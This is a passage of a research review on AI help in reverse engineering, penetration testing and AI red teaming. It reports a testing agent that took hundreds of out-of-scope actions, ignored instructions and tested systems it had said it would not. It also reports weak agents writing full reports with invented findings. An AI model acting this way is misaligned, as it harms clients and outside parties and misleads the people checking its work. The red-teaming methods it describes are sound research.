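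Some accounts of the study make the problem sound much more common. In a blog post published through EURECOM, a French research institute, the researchers wrote that participants pursued false hypotheses introduced by the model in about 20% of sessions. The paper documents this in only three of the 48 assisted sessions, or about 6%. Of the 96 write-ups, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, but half of those 20 came from unassisted work. The researchers also named experts among those most affected in the post, but the paper describes the three cases without mentioning the participants' skill.

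The kind of mistake differed slightly. The three nonexistent overflows were the only inventions in any write-up, and all the other misunderstandings were wrong descriptions of things that existed. Help may have changed the type of error without changing how many write-ups contained one, but three cases are too few to be sure. The difference would matter to a client, because an invented flaw in a penetration-test report sends engineers to repair something that works.

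### Asking early and asking often

Basque and colleagues also compared the ten participants with the highest understanding rates on their assisted program with the ten who had the lowest. The two groups did not differ significantly in the total number of questions they asked the model. However, the best performers asked fewer questions per function, an average of 1.71 compared with 3.43, and used the model less on long functions.

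Nine of the top ten also asked the model all their questions about a function during their first visit to that function, and only two other participants did this. These 11 averaged 0.13 points a minute, compared with 0.08 across all participants.

This can be reconciled with the idea that early suggestions cause anchoring, if early help is useful for descriptions and dangerous for hunches about where the flaw lies. Of the early askers' questions, 41% were requests for a summary of a function, and only 2% were requests to find vulnerabilities. An analyst can check a summary against the code on the screen beside it, but checking whether a suspected flaw is real takes much longer.

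It is also possible that asking early had no effect. Someone who understands a function immediately has no reason to return with more questions. Because the understanding rate is a score divided by time, anyone who finishes quickly will also tend to have a high rate and few return visits. The groups also differed in skill, with five experts in the top ten and one in the bottom ten. Telling testers to consult the model as soon as they see a function is reasonable to try, but nobody in this experiment was randomly assigned to do it.

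Practice with language models did not seem to matter much. Participants who often used them for reverse engineering had about the same understanding rates as those who seldom did, although they asked fewer questions (20 on average, compared with 35). Participants' opinions of the help were also unreliable, as many experts praised features that had brought them no measurable gain. One more critical expert admitted to being "prone to try to go faster and be less careful" with the model available.

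### AI agents on the same two programs

These results describe assistants that are now far behind the best models. In October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine newer models (*Humans vs. Machines*, 2026). Each model worked as an agent, operating IDA Pro by itself, deciding what to examine and writing up its own solution. Like the human participants, the agents could not run the programs. Each agent attempted each program five times, and another model, GPT-5.1, graded the write-ups on the same seven facts. In a sample of 200 grading decisions, 94.5% matched the consensus of three human annotators.

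| Who analysed the program | Average score on RPC | Average score on Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten worst people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the ten best people on both programs, meaning the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than one point. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

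The human figures probably include some people who worked with a model's help. Doria and colleagues picked the ten participants with the highest understanding rates on each program from all 48, half of whom had that help on any given program. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call the ten unassisted.

Agents may also have a smaller advantage on other software. The source code of both programs was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. Both programs are also tiny. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that some had too much decompiled code for even a model that can take in a million tokens (fragments of text) at once. The proportion that were too large ranged from 2% of Linux system programs to 39% of Windows applications.

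Even so, the change in the models alters what to expect from assistance. On programs like these, a typical expert working with one of the three strongest agents would be the less accurate partner, as were the people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The expert would then probably do better with the agent than alone (positive augmentation), and the greater danger would be that the pair does worse than the agent alone (negative synergy).

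This depends on which model the expert uses. Agents scored zero in 17 runs. In about 70% of those runs, the agent made no more than two useful tool calls but still produced a full write-up, with invented claims in place of evidence. All of these runs came from open-weight models, although Kimi K3, one of the three strongest agents, is also open-weight. A tester who delegated the work to one of the weaker agents would receive an analysis that looked complete, even though the agent had barely examined the program.

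Labelling may be essential for people, but the strong agents show that it is not essential to understanding a program in general. They had tools for renaming functions and adding comments but never used them, and they rarely went back to code they had already read. On RPC, repeat visits made up a median of 8% of the strong agents' function views, compared with 86% of the best people's. An agent can keep an entire small program in its working memory, while a person needs names and notes to keep track of it. The practical drawback is that anyone who takes over from such an agent gets its conclusions but no labels to help check them against the code.

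Skilled people have changed how they work as well. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, Zion Basque, the first author of the 2026 study, describes a qualifying round for the DEF CON hacking contest. Nobody on the team had a decompiler open, and each person instead directed coding agents, suggesting broad lines of attack and discarding exploits that didn't work. This is much closer to goal-level delegation than to the right-click menus of the earlier experiment. Doria and colleagues tested recent agents without a skilled person directing them, but in the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, experienced testers used a 2026 coding agent.

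## A penetration-testing trial: higher averages, repeated routes and missed findings

The experiments with 2024 models found no clear change in experts' performance. Yu and colleagues tested a 2026 agent over a full working day, and testers who used it scored more than twice as high on average as those who didn't. Yet the highest scorer worked without AI, and the unaided testers made 11 serious findings that nobody in the assisted group made. The assisted testers also went outside the authorized scope far more often.

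### Twenty matched pairs on one network

Most of the 40 participants were experienced. Each group of 20 contained three people with extensive real-world testing experience, ten with sustained independent experience, six with established hands-on experience and one with some practical project work. The researchers paired people with similar backgrounds, considering their experience with language models where they could, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with AI.

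Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, knowing only one address and the authorized scope. A firewall separated the outer zone, which held the public-facing services, from three internal zones. The unaided testers could not use any language model, while the assisted testers could use only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model's Chinese developer, DeepSeek (2026), describes it as the smallest in a new family. It beat every listed rival on the cybersecurity test CyberGym but trailed the best American models on several other tests, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Yu and colleagues chose it partly because it could support authorized testing without frequent safety interruptions.

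All 20 assisted testers began by delegating goals to the model, so the results apply less directly to testers who only ask a model for an occasional command.

The researchers split each report into separate findings and checked them against the recorded evidence. They accepted 128 distinct findings, including those the agent made in one run on its own. Two experts graded each finding as Critical (8 points, for complete control of a machine), High (5, for substantial unauthorized access), Medium (3), Low (2) or Informational (1). They agreed on 115 of the 128 grades, and a third expert helped settle the rest.

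These points don't measure how hard a finding was to make. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used the same points in a study of ten professionals but added a score for technical difficulty. The professional with the most severity points dropped to third place once the difficulty score was added. A difficulty score might have narrowed or widened the gap between the two groups in the later trial.

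### Large average gains

The assisted testers averaged 65.95 points and the unaided testers 26.75, an augmentation of +39.2 points. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the assisted tester had both a higher score and more findings. Thirteen assisted testers and three unaided testers made findings on the internal network. The AI cost about 5% of what the researchers paid the participants.

| Output | Unaided testers (20) | Assisted testers (20) | Agent alone (one run) |
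|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Average number of accepted findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Testers with findings on the internal network | 3 | 13 | None |
| Distinct findings by the whole group | 62 | 104 | 22 |
| Testers who acted outside the scope | 2 | 15 | – |
| Total actions outside the scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

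High and Critical findings accounted for 30.55 of the 39.2 extra points, although less serious findings increased by a larger proportion.

Much of the benefit came from getting more testers past the outer zone, which 13 did with AI and three did without it. All 40 testers gained a foothold in the outer zone. Those who got no further made findings on an average of 1.59 machines without AI and 1.86 with it. Those who got inside averaged 8.00 without AI and 7.77 with it. The agent may still have helped testers once they were inside, because the three unaided testers who got in were probably very good, while the 13 assisted testers probably included people who could not have done it alone.

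Yu and colleagues do not give scores by level of experience, so the effect on experienced testers has to be inferred from the pairs. The equal numbers in the two groups suggest that both members of each pair were at the same level. If so, 13 pairs came from the upper two levels, and the assisted tester led in at least 11 of them, since there were only two exceptions among all the pairs. Assistance therefore probably benefited most of the experienced testers. It could still have harmed the most experienced, because only three pairs were at the top level and both exceptions could be among them.

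The unaided baseline may also have been unusually low. Half the unaided testers made two findings or fewer in eight hours. In the researchers' separate survey of practitioners, 90% used AI tools in more than a quarter of their testing projects. If the participants had similar habits, many in the human-only condition were working without a tool they normally relied on. A veteran who still works mostly by hand might gain less from the agent. Motivation could matter too, since participants received only about $150 for the day, and an agent keeps working when its supervisor loses interest.

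### The top score and the findings that only unaided testers made

The top unaided score of 158 was exceptional. Excluding it lowers the unaided average from 26.75 across 20 testers to about 20 across the other 19. The top two assisted testers scored 135 and 126.

The agent might have held this person back by leading them towards its usual methods, or the same person might have scored 200 with it, since a random draw decided which member of the pair worked without AI. One top score among 20 people isn't enough to tell which is true. Researchers would need to observe strong testers in both conditions, as Basque and colleagues did with reverse engineers.

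The missed findings are better evidence of a loss, because they involve more than one result. Together, the 20 assisted testers made 58 findings that the 20 unaided testers did not, but they missed 16 that the unaided testers made, about a quarter of everything the unaided group found. Those 16 included ten High findings and one Critical finding.

Some of these gaps would have appeared even if nobody had used AI. Lin and colleagues had ten professionals test a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of the ten found the same two, but most of the others had only one or two finders each. Two groups drawn from those ten people would each have missed many of the other's findings. The 16 missed findings show that assisted testing didn't find everything that unaided testing could, but the agent may not have caused the omissions.

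### Did the agent make the testers more alike?

The assisted testers made 306 accepted findings, of which 104 were distinct, so each distinct finding came up about 2.9 times on average. The unaided testers made 112, of which 62 were distinct, or about 1.8 times each. The higher repetition among assisted testers could simply reflect their larger number of findings, because people who find more things in the same network will repeat one another more often even if they work independently.

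The team coverage formula can roughly allow for this. Suppose the network had only the 128 known findings, all equally easy to make. Twenty independent testers making 15.3 findings each would then cover about 118 of them, and 20 making 5.6 each would cover about 76. The assisted group covered 88% of its predicted total and the unaided group 82%, so by this measure the assisted testers' findings were slightly less alike.

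The result depends on how many weaknesses nobody found. If there were 200 possible findings, the predictions would be 159 for the assisted group and 87 for the unaided group. The assisted group would have reached only 65% of its prediction and the unaided group 72%, which would make the assisted testers look more alike. The findings also varied in difficulty, and many were available only to testers who had got inside. The number of repeats is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent caused homogenization.

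Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 first did so through the same web application, GoFinance. Two of the three unaided testers who got inside exploited the network's gateway, which ran the VyOS operating system, but no assisted tester got in that way.

This difference could easily be luck. If two people in the trial were going to break through the gateway whether or not they had AI, there was a one-in-four chance that the random draws would place both in the unaided group. The assisted runs make the agent's influence more plausible. The agent tried the gateway attack in only one of the 20 runs, because the tester explicitly told it to. That attempt failed, and the agent then got in through GoFinance. Yu and colleagues do not report how many unaided testers tried the gateway and failed, so we can't compare how often each group considered it.

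GoFinance may also have been the easiest way in, which would have given testers a good reason to converge on it. When the agent worked alone, it spent its time on a different web application, SeaCMS, and never reached the internal network. So some of the convergence in the assisted group came from people redirecting the agent, as one participant did when the attack on SeaCMS stalled.

There is reasonable evidence that the assisted testers' routes converged, but the group's total coverage still rose from 62 findings to 104. The narrower risk is that a client who received only the assisted reports might fix GoFinance and leave the gateway open. For a client who can afford only one tester, that risk matters much less than the chance of learning that an outsider can reach the internal network at all, which was 65% with help and 15% without.

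### When testers overruled the agent

The agent reported to two assisted testers that it had run out of promising attacks. One tester accepted this and stopped. The other asked for a broader search, and the agent found another foothold and got into the internal network.

The agent's assessment may have anchored the tester who stopped, although this is only one case and an unaided tester might have given up sooner. Other people with the same agent and an identical network found routes inside. The bad advice here was to stop looking, rather than to follow a wrong lead. Such an error would be hard to detect from a report, since the client would see only a shorter list of findings.

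In other cases, testers intervened when the agent persisted with a slow attack. One stopped an attempt to guess passwords and prioritized other targets. Another noticed that an attack was taking longer than experience suggested and told the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem and went on to gain full control of an internal machine. The agent sometimes corrected testers too, as when it pointed out that one had misread information about how the networks were connected.

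Yu and colleagues recorded 1,131 interventions by the 20 assisted testers. In nearly half of these, the tester told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth, the tester restricted or stopped it. Most interventions did not change the route of the attack. The agent switched routes after 31% of all interventions and added a new route while keeping the old one after another 4%.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Two testers used roughly the same amount of AI processing, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. A successful attack also creates more decisions, because a tester who gets inside has new machines to choose from and new access to use, so the correlation alone doesn't show that everyone should intervene more. Another tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, although the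 agent did about three times as much processing in that run as in the run that scored 135.

The survey respondents were similarly cautious about leaving decisions to the model. About 93% of those who answered the question used models in more than a quarter of cases to analyse vulnerabilities and choose a direction of attack, but only 44% thought a model could do this on its own or with limited checking.

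### The agent on its own

The researchers also ran the same agent for the same length of time without a person. It made 22 findings and scored 76, compared with an average of 65.95 for assisted testers. Synergy on average score was therefore about −10. By that measure, a typical client would have done slightly better with the agent alone than with an assisted tester.

The result reverses if the client mainly wants to know whether an attacker can reach the internal network. Of the 20 assisted testers, 13 made findings there, while the agent made none. The agent's high score came from many findings in the outer zone, including eight that no participant made in either condition.

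One run is weak evidence about what the agent can do alone. If it had a 65% chance of getting inside without a person, the same as the assisted testers' success rate, it would fail in about one run in three. Results often vary like this between runs. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The negative synergy on score is also uncertain because it depends on the same single run.

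Stronger agents may also need less human direction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put models with publicly released weights, such as DeepSeek's, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised a well-secured simulated network without human help in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had no cyber safeguards and faced no security team, and a setup error gave it a head start. Still, if an agent always gets in on its own, a person cannot raise its success rate. The advantage of human direction in the trial by Yu and colleagues might then disappear, although a person could still find routes the agent overlooks.

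### More findings to check

Assisted testers submitted 411 candidate findings for the experts to check, and unaided testers submitted 139. The experts rejected 25.5% of the assisted findings and about 19% of the unaided ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The number of rejected findings grew much more than the error rate. On average, each assisted tester submitted about five findings that the experts rejected, compared with between one and two for each unaided tester. Some of these were not false but merely extended another finding, such as exporting more data with database access that the tester had already demonstrated. Somebody still had to read and check them. Maintainers of open-source software face a similar burden with AI-generated bug reports.

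Some of the false claims could have badly misled a client. One assisted report described a suspected password-reset flaw as a successful account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. A second assisted tester's report named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords. A third assisted tester marked the password-reset flaw as unproven, telling the agent to write that the attack was incomplete. Ruth had done the same with a similar suspicion about the freight company's portal.

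The trial did not measure how well testers understood the network, so it did not directly test whether delegation reduced that understanding. Naming the wrong machine could reflect such a loss, because someone who had extracted the passwords by hand would probably remember which machine they came from. But unaided testers also make mistakes in their reports.

The agent's work was hard to check, partly because the 20 assisted tests produced 2,250 files and other records, and the proof of one finding could be spread across several of them. The agent also left results out of its reports after long sessions. Two testers recovered some of these by asking it to review its earlier records. In another case, a tester could not reproduce an attack from the agent's instructions, which led the agent to correct both the instructions and the report.

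### Outside the authorized scope

Fifteen assisted testers took at least one action outside the authorized scope, compared with two unaided testers. The assisted group took 505 such actions and the unaided group eight. Four assisted testers accounted for 87% of their group's total, but even without those four and their partners, 11 of 16 assisted testers went out of scope, compared with two of 16 unaided testers.

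The extra work that assisted testers did explains little of the difference, because they took about 1.7 out-of-scope actions for every accepted finding, while unaided testers took fewer than 0.1. More of the assisted testers also reached the internal network, where they might have discovered more forbidden networks. But that can't fully explain the difference either, because at least two of the 15 made no findings on the internal network, and the agent working alone took 73 out-of-scope actions without reaching it.

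The agent sometimes ignored clear instructions. When one tester asked it to check connections to two authorized internal networks, it discovered a third network and tested that too. In another run, it refused to test systems outside the scope but later did so anyway. The agent also led a tester to select an out-of-scope network by offering it as a possible next target. It treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognizing that the network was outside the original scope.

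The ten unaided professionals in the earlier study by Lin and colleagues also took no out-of-scope actions. Neither did the AI agents, although a researcher watched them constantly and could stop them at any time. Participants in the later trial could stop their agent too, but a single instruction could set off a long series of actions against several targets, which made it hard to catch each one in time.

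In this trial, straying harmed no outsiders because everything happened in an isolated environment. But a client's network may connect to suppliers, hospitals or other companies. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. An assisted tester could therefore score much higher and still produce a worse penetration test for a client with strict legal limits.

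Practitioners report the same problem. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 43% of those who mainly used goal-level delegation named going beyond scope or safety limits as one of their most frequent problems, compared with 6% of those who mainly used local assistance. The local-assistance group had only 18 people. Respondents could also choose at most two problems, so the goal-level group may have chosen scope more often partly because other problems were less common. For example, 18% of that group named unreliable attack code, compared with 39% of the local-assistance group.

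Of the 167 respondents, 85% would keep a person involved even if AI could complete the technical work alone. Their most common reason was to control risk and enforce safety limits. But in the trial, 15 of the 20 assisted tests went out of scope even though a person was present in all of them, so the researchers recommend technical limits on what an agent can reach.

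## Studies of people who red-team AI models with AI help

No study of attacks on AI models closely matches the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues. Few studies have compared people attacking a language model with and without AI help. The best controlled comparison, from September 2026, used students who had mostly never red-teamed before. The main 2026 study of experienced practitioners had no control group. Other evidence comes from simulations without people and from an online platform whose users chose how to work. All of this evidence bears only indirectly on whether AI help makes skilled red teamers worse.

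### Early tools

*Models in the Loop* (2021), published before ChatGPT's release, studied crowdworkers who used a generative model to help them write questions meant to defeat a question-answering system. The researchers believed they were the first to give crowdworkers such an assistant during the task.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), contractors looked for inputs that a text classifier would get wrong, after it had already learned from earlier attacks of this kind. Each success took them an average of 44 minutes by hand and 26 minutes with a tool that helped them rewrite text. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, reports that another early tool, AdaTest, made users 5 to 10 times as effective at finding bugs. These figures don't measure how varied the attacks or bugs were.

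Some later studies recruited experienced people. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) observed industry practitioners thinking aloud as they used an extended version of AdaTest. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) had 18 experienced red teamers at Apple try a tool for adding new sentences to test data. Both studies mainly examined how useful the tools were and how people worked with them.

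In *CulturalTeaming*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned students from a language-processing class to receive more or less AI help. The students wrote multiple-choice questions about different cultures that they hoped AI models would get wrong. Both groups could test draft questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one group also had a model to draft questions and suggest revisions. Nine models later answered 51.4% of that group's questions correctly, compared with 54.3% of the other group's, so the extra help made the questions slightly harder at most.

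Students with suggestions made about seven more revisions than students without them, and rated the system higher for sparking their creativity (4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.58). Students without suggestions tended to drop a question that wasn't working and start on a new scenario. Repeated revision can make a question harder, but a group that keeps revising its first ideas may try fewer ideas overall.

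### Seventy-one students and a shopping assistant

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of red teaming with and without AI help. In February 2026, 71 students at a US university attacked a chatbot that recommends products. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI help. To balance out the effect of practice, 35 worked alone first and 36 had help first.

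The help consisted of three assistants, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One suggested attacks, which students could send, edit or ignore. When a student ended a conversation, a second pointed out possible failures in the chatbot's answers and rated how serious they were. A third drafted the report.

| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 248 | 310 |
| Attacks judged successful | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
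| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure covered per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Augmentation was therefore +10.2 percentage points on the average success rate. Synergy is unknown, because the assistants never attacked the chatbot without a student.

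Some of the gain may reflect a change in judging rather than better attacks. The students themselves decided whether an attack had succeeded, and with help they decided after seeing the second assistant's verdict. That assistant reported a failure in 89% of the assisted attacks, and the student recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those cases. Some students said that it caught problems they would have missed, and others that it flagged harmless answers. The extra failures students recorded are a benefit only if they were real, not false alarms the students accepted. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved help.

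The attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time without help and 12.9% of the time in the assisted session. The first assistant's own suggestions succeeded 19.1% of the time, a difference from 12.9% that could be due to chance. The students may have learned from the suggestions they saw. But they also had the second assistant's verdicts on their own attacks, and those who chose to write their own in the assisted session may have been the more capable students.

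### Who could have done worse?

Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 had no successes in either session. Only students who had succeeded without help could do worse with it. There were 11 unaided successes, so the six students who did worse came from a group of at most 11.

Luck could easily explain this. Students sent an average of fewer than five attacks each with help. Someone with a 16.5% chance of success on each of four attacks will fail at all four about half the time. A student who happened to succeed once without help would therefore often do worse in the session with help, whether or not the help was useful.

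The experiment shows that AI help benefited beginners on a task they found very hard, but it provides almost no evidence about people who regularly succeed on their own. Researchers would need skilled participants or an easier target to detect a drop in performance.

### More strategies each, but perhaps similar attacks

AI help did not reduce the range of strategies that the class tried. Park and colleagues sorted the attacks into 12 strategies, and the students collectively tried all of them both with and without help. With 71 people, though, coverage was complete even without help, so it could not improve.

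AI help would probably have benefited smaller teams. Only two of the 71 students tried each of the two rarest strategies without help, while at least four tried each strategy with help. A random group of five students would have a 14% chance of including someone who had tried a particular one of those two strategies without help, and at least a 26% chance with it.

The count of strategies doesn't measure whether the attacks within each strategy became more alike. The first assistant worked from one reference example per strategy, and 33 students sent only attacks it had written. Six students described being anchored by its suggestions. One reported, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." Such imitation might explain why students' own attacks succeeded more often and why some students felt their thinking had narrowed.

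The reports also suggest that students used their own skills less when they had help. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student felt more connected to the reports on unaided attacks and said of the assisted work, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." But the researchers did not test what the students understood about the chatbot, and the unedited drafts may have been good enough.

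### Practitioners and invented people

*PersonaTeaming* (May 2026) is more relevant to skilled people because its 11 participants evaluated or red-teamed generative AI for a living. They tried a tool built by researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University. The user describes an invented person, or *persona*, and a model rewrites a starting request the way that person might phrase it. The user can then edit the result, ask for suggestions or revise the persona.

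Each participant first spent about 10 minutes modifying requests by hand, then 10 minutes with a tool that offered fixed categories of risk and styles of attack, and finally 30 minutes with the persona tool. Everyone followed the same order, so any improvement could have come from practice or, in the last session, from having more time. The researchers describe the work with the tools as more effective, but they do not give success rates for the three sessions. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the practitioners did better or worse with the tools than they would have alone.

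In the persona session, participants' number of successes rose with the number of edits they made to the model's attacks (a correlation of 0.79) and fell with the number of personas they wrote (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote more personas than anyone else, made three edits and never succeeded. Basque and colleagues similarly found that reverse engineers did well when they renamed a function by hand after reading the model's summary. But each edit is also another chance to succeed, and in a session of fixed length, time spent on personas leaves less time for editing.

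The practitioners found writing personas a natural way to contribute, and none described feeling replaced. All were surprised by attacks the model produced from their descriptions. Several valued the suggestions mainly as a way out of repetitive thinking and did not follow them closely. Writing about an invented person also gave some of them emotional distance. One participant held back when writing in the first person because it "felt too close". A tool might help people like this by making unpleasant work easier, even if its ideas are ordinary.

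The researchers measured the variety of attacks only when the system ran without practitioners. Averaged over six target models, an existing automated method succeeded 15.3% of the time. Adding one fixed expert persona raised this to as much as 25.7%, but the attacks shared slightly more of their words. When the system kept inventing new expert personas, 22.3% of attacks succeeded, and they shared fewer words than under the original method. At least for an automated attacker, then, relying on one successful persona can narrow the search, and changing personas can make attacks more varied but somewhat less successful than with the best fixed persona.

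The size of such gains depends on the target model. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the automated system, reported improvements of up to 144% against one model, GPT-4o. In the later paper, the largest average improvement across the six models was 68%.

### How instructions shape the search

A model's suggestion can work like an instruction, because it directs attention to one kind of failure and away from others. Feffer and colleagues studied the instructions that organizers write for red teamers. Only the first of the study's two parts draws on work by people.

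The review covers 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. Instructions varied greatly. Some simply told participants to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Instructions for people often suggested topics and attack strategies. Two exercises on the same system may therefore involve very different tasks. The review does not show how much the wording changed what people found, because the exercises also differed in their participants, targets and time limits.

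In the second part, a simulation, Feffer and colleagues had a model rewrite instructions from five real exercises to cover three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 sets of instructions to attack five models. It made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 were usable, and another model judged whether each had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate of the simulated attacks |
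|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | Broadly 18.3%, moderately 16.1%, precisely 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of precise instructions varied by type of harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with broad instructions to 12.5% with precise ones. For psychological harm, it was highest with precise instructions. The largest gap in the table is between instructions with and without examples, but the examples may not explain all of it. The researchers compared the original texts that had examples with those that did not, rather than adding or removing examples, and the five texts also differed in other ways.

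A suggestion containing a worked example might therefore make assisted testers' attacks more successful. But people may respond less strongly than models do, because people can ignore a suggestion and language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. The simulation also measured only the attacks' success, not their variety, so we can't tell from it whether examples make attacks more alike.

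A model's suggestions can also be limited by what the person asks for. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, students chose which types of failure to target, and the first assistant then proposed attacks of those types. This may explain why help increased the number of strategies each student tried but hardly changed the number of failure types. A student who never thought of privacy could receive many inventive suggestions and still not test it. Feffer and colleagues argue that when an exercise finds few harms of some kind, the result partly reflects the instructions testers were given. By the same reasoning, it would also partly reflect the suggestions they received.

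### An attacker that succeeds more and varies less

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied how the variety of an automated attacker's attacks changes as it learns from its successes. In each of 12 rounds, an attacking model trained twice on its recent attempts, rewarded only for success, and then a defending model trained on the successful attacks. Tava ran the experiment three times. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated how far apart the eight were in meaning, using a model that represents texts as points in space.

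By the end, the attacks had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread. Longer texts tend to look more similar on this measure, and the attacks had grown longer, but the loss was still 28% to 32% among attacks of similar length. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

In two of the three runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, so the findings are probably less precise than stated.

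The experiment shows that variety can fall sharply while the success rate rises, so a team that tracks only its success rate might not notice the loss. No people took part, so the experiment can't show that assisted testers become less varied. The loss came from repeatedly training a model on success, which a tester doesn't do by asking an ordinary chatbot for ideas. The tester may also keep returning to whatever worked last time, though.

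Eight attacks from one trained attacker are roughly like the suggestions that eight testers would receive from the same tool. Although the attacks became less varied during training, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the eight succeeded rose from 15–23% before training to 100% by the end. But if most of those successes exploit the same weakness, a developer who fixes it may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. By the end, the largest family of attacks accounted for 79% of the successes in one run and 32% in another. So separately trained attackers may not all narrow in the same way, and testers who use different tools might keep some of the variety that a shared tool would remove.

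### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

Crucible, an online platform run by the security company Dreadnode, hosts capture-the-flag challenges involving AI models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Users who automated had a higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on some of them only one or two people used automation.

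The researchers inferred automation from the number, timing and content of requests, so the study doesn't compare people with and without AI help. Someone who copied a chatbot's ideas into Crucible one at a time could count as manual, and someone who ran a simple script without any AI could count as automated.

Users also chose their own approach, and people who can write an attack script may be better at the challenges anyway. The classification adds another bias in favour of automation. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so a user who gave up after three attempts would usually count as a manual failure. Other biases make automation look less effective, because quick successes tend to count as manual and people have little reason to write a script unless a challenge is hard.

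Among the automated cases, users who relied on automation alone succeeded 76.9% of the time, and those who combined it with manual sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time. Many in the second group may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would make theirs the harder cases, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that human involvement made the tools less effective. The purely automated cases also differ from the model-only condition in the three-condition comparison, because a person had chosen or written the program.

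Successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated work. One person solved a challenge by hand on the twelfth attempt, while an automated session on a different challenge succeeded on its 614th. Few people would continue by hand after 613 failures, so part of automation's advantage may come from making more attempts rather than from better ideas.

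## Hacking contests and bug reports: what happens outside the laboratory

Hacking contests and public bug reports cover far more people, including some very skilled ones, than any of the trials. But as on Crucible, nobody randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

### Twenty-four hours with an AI assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study. Of these, 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three counted as experts by their own ratings of their knowledge. Participants could use a chat assistant that offered three of Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

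Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61% expected to refine answers with it step by step. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Such delegation had a prevalence of 38%, while refining answers, asking for confirmation and rejecting suggestions averaged 16%.

Most participants had also said they preferred to understand code before running it. But they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the AI suggested and typically replied with a command's output within 23 seconds. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these players were acting as little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

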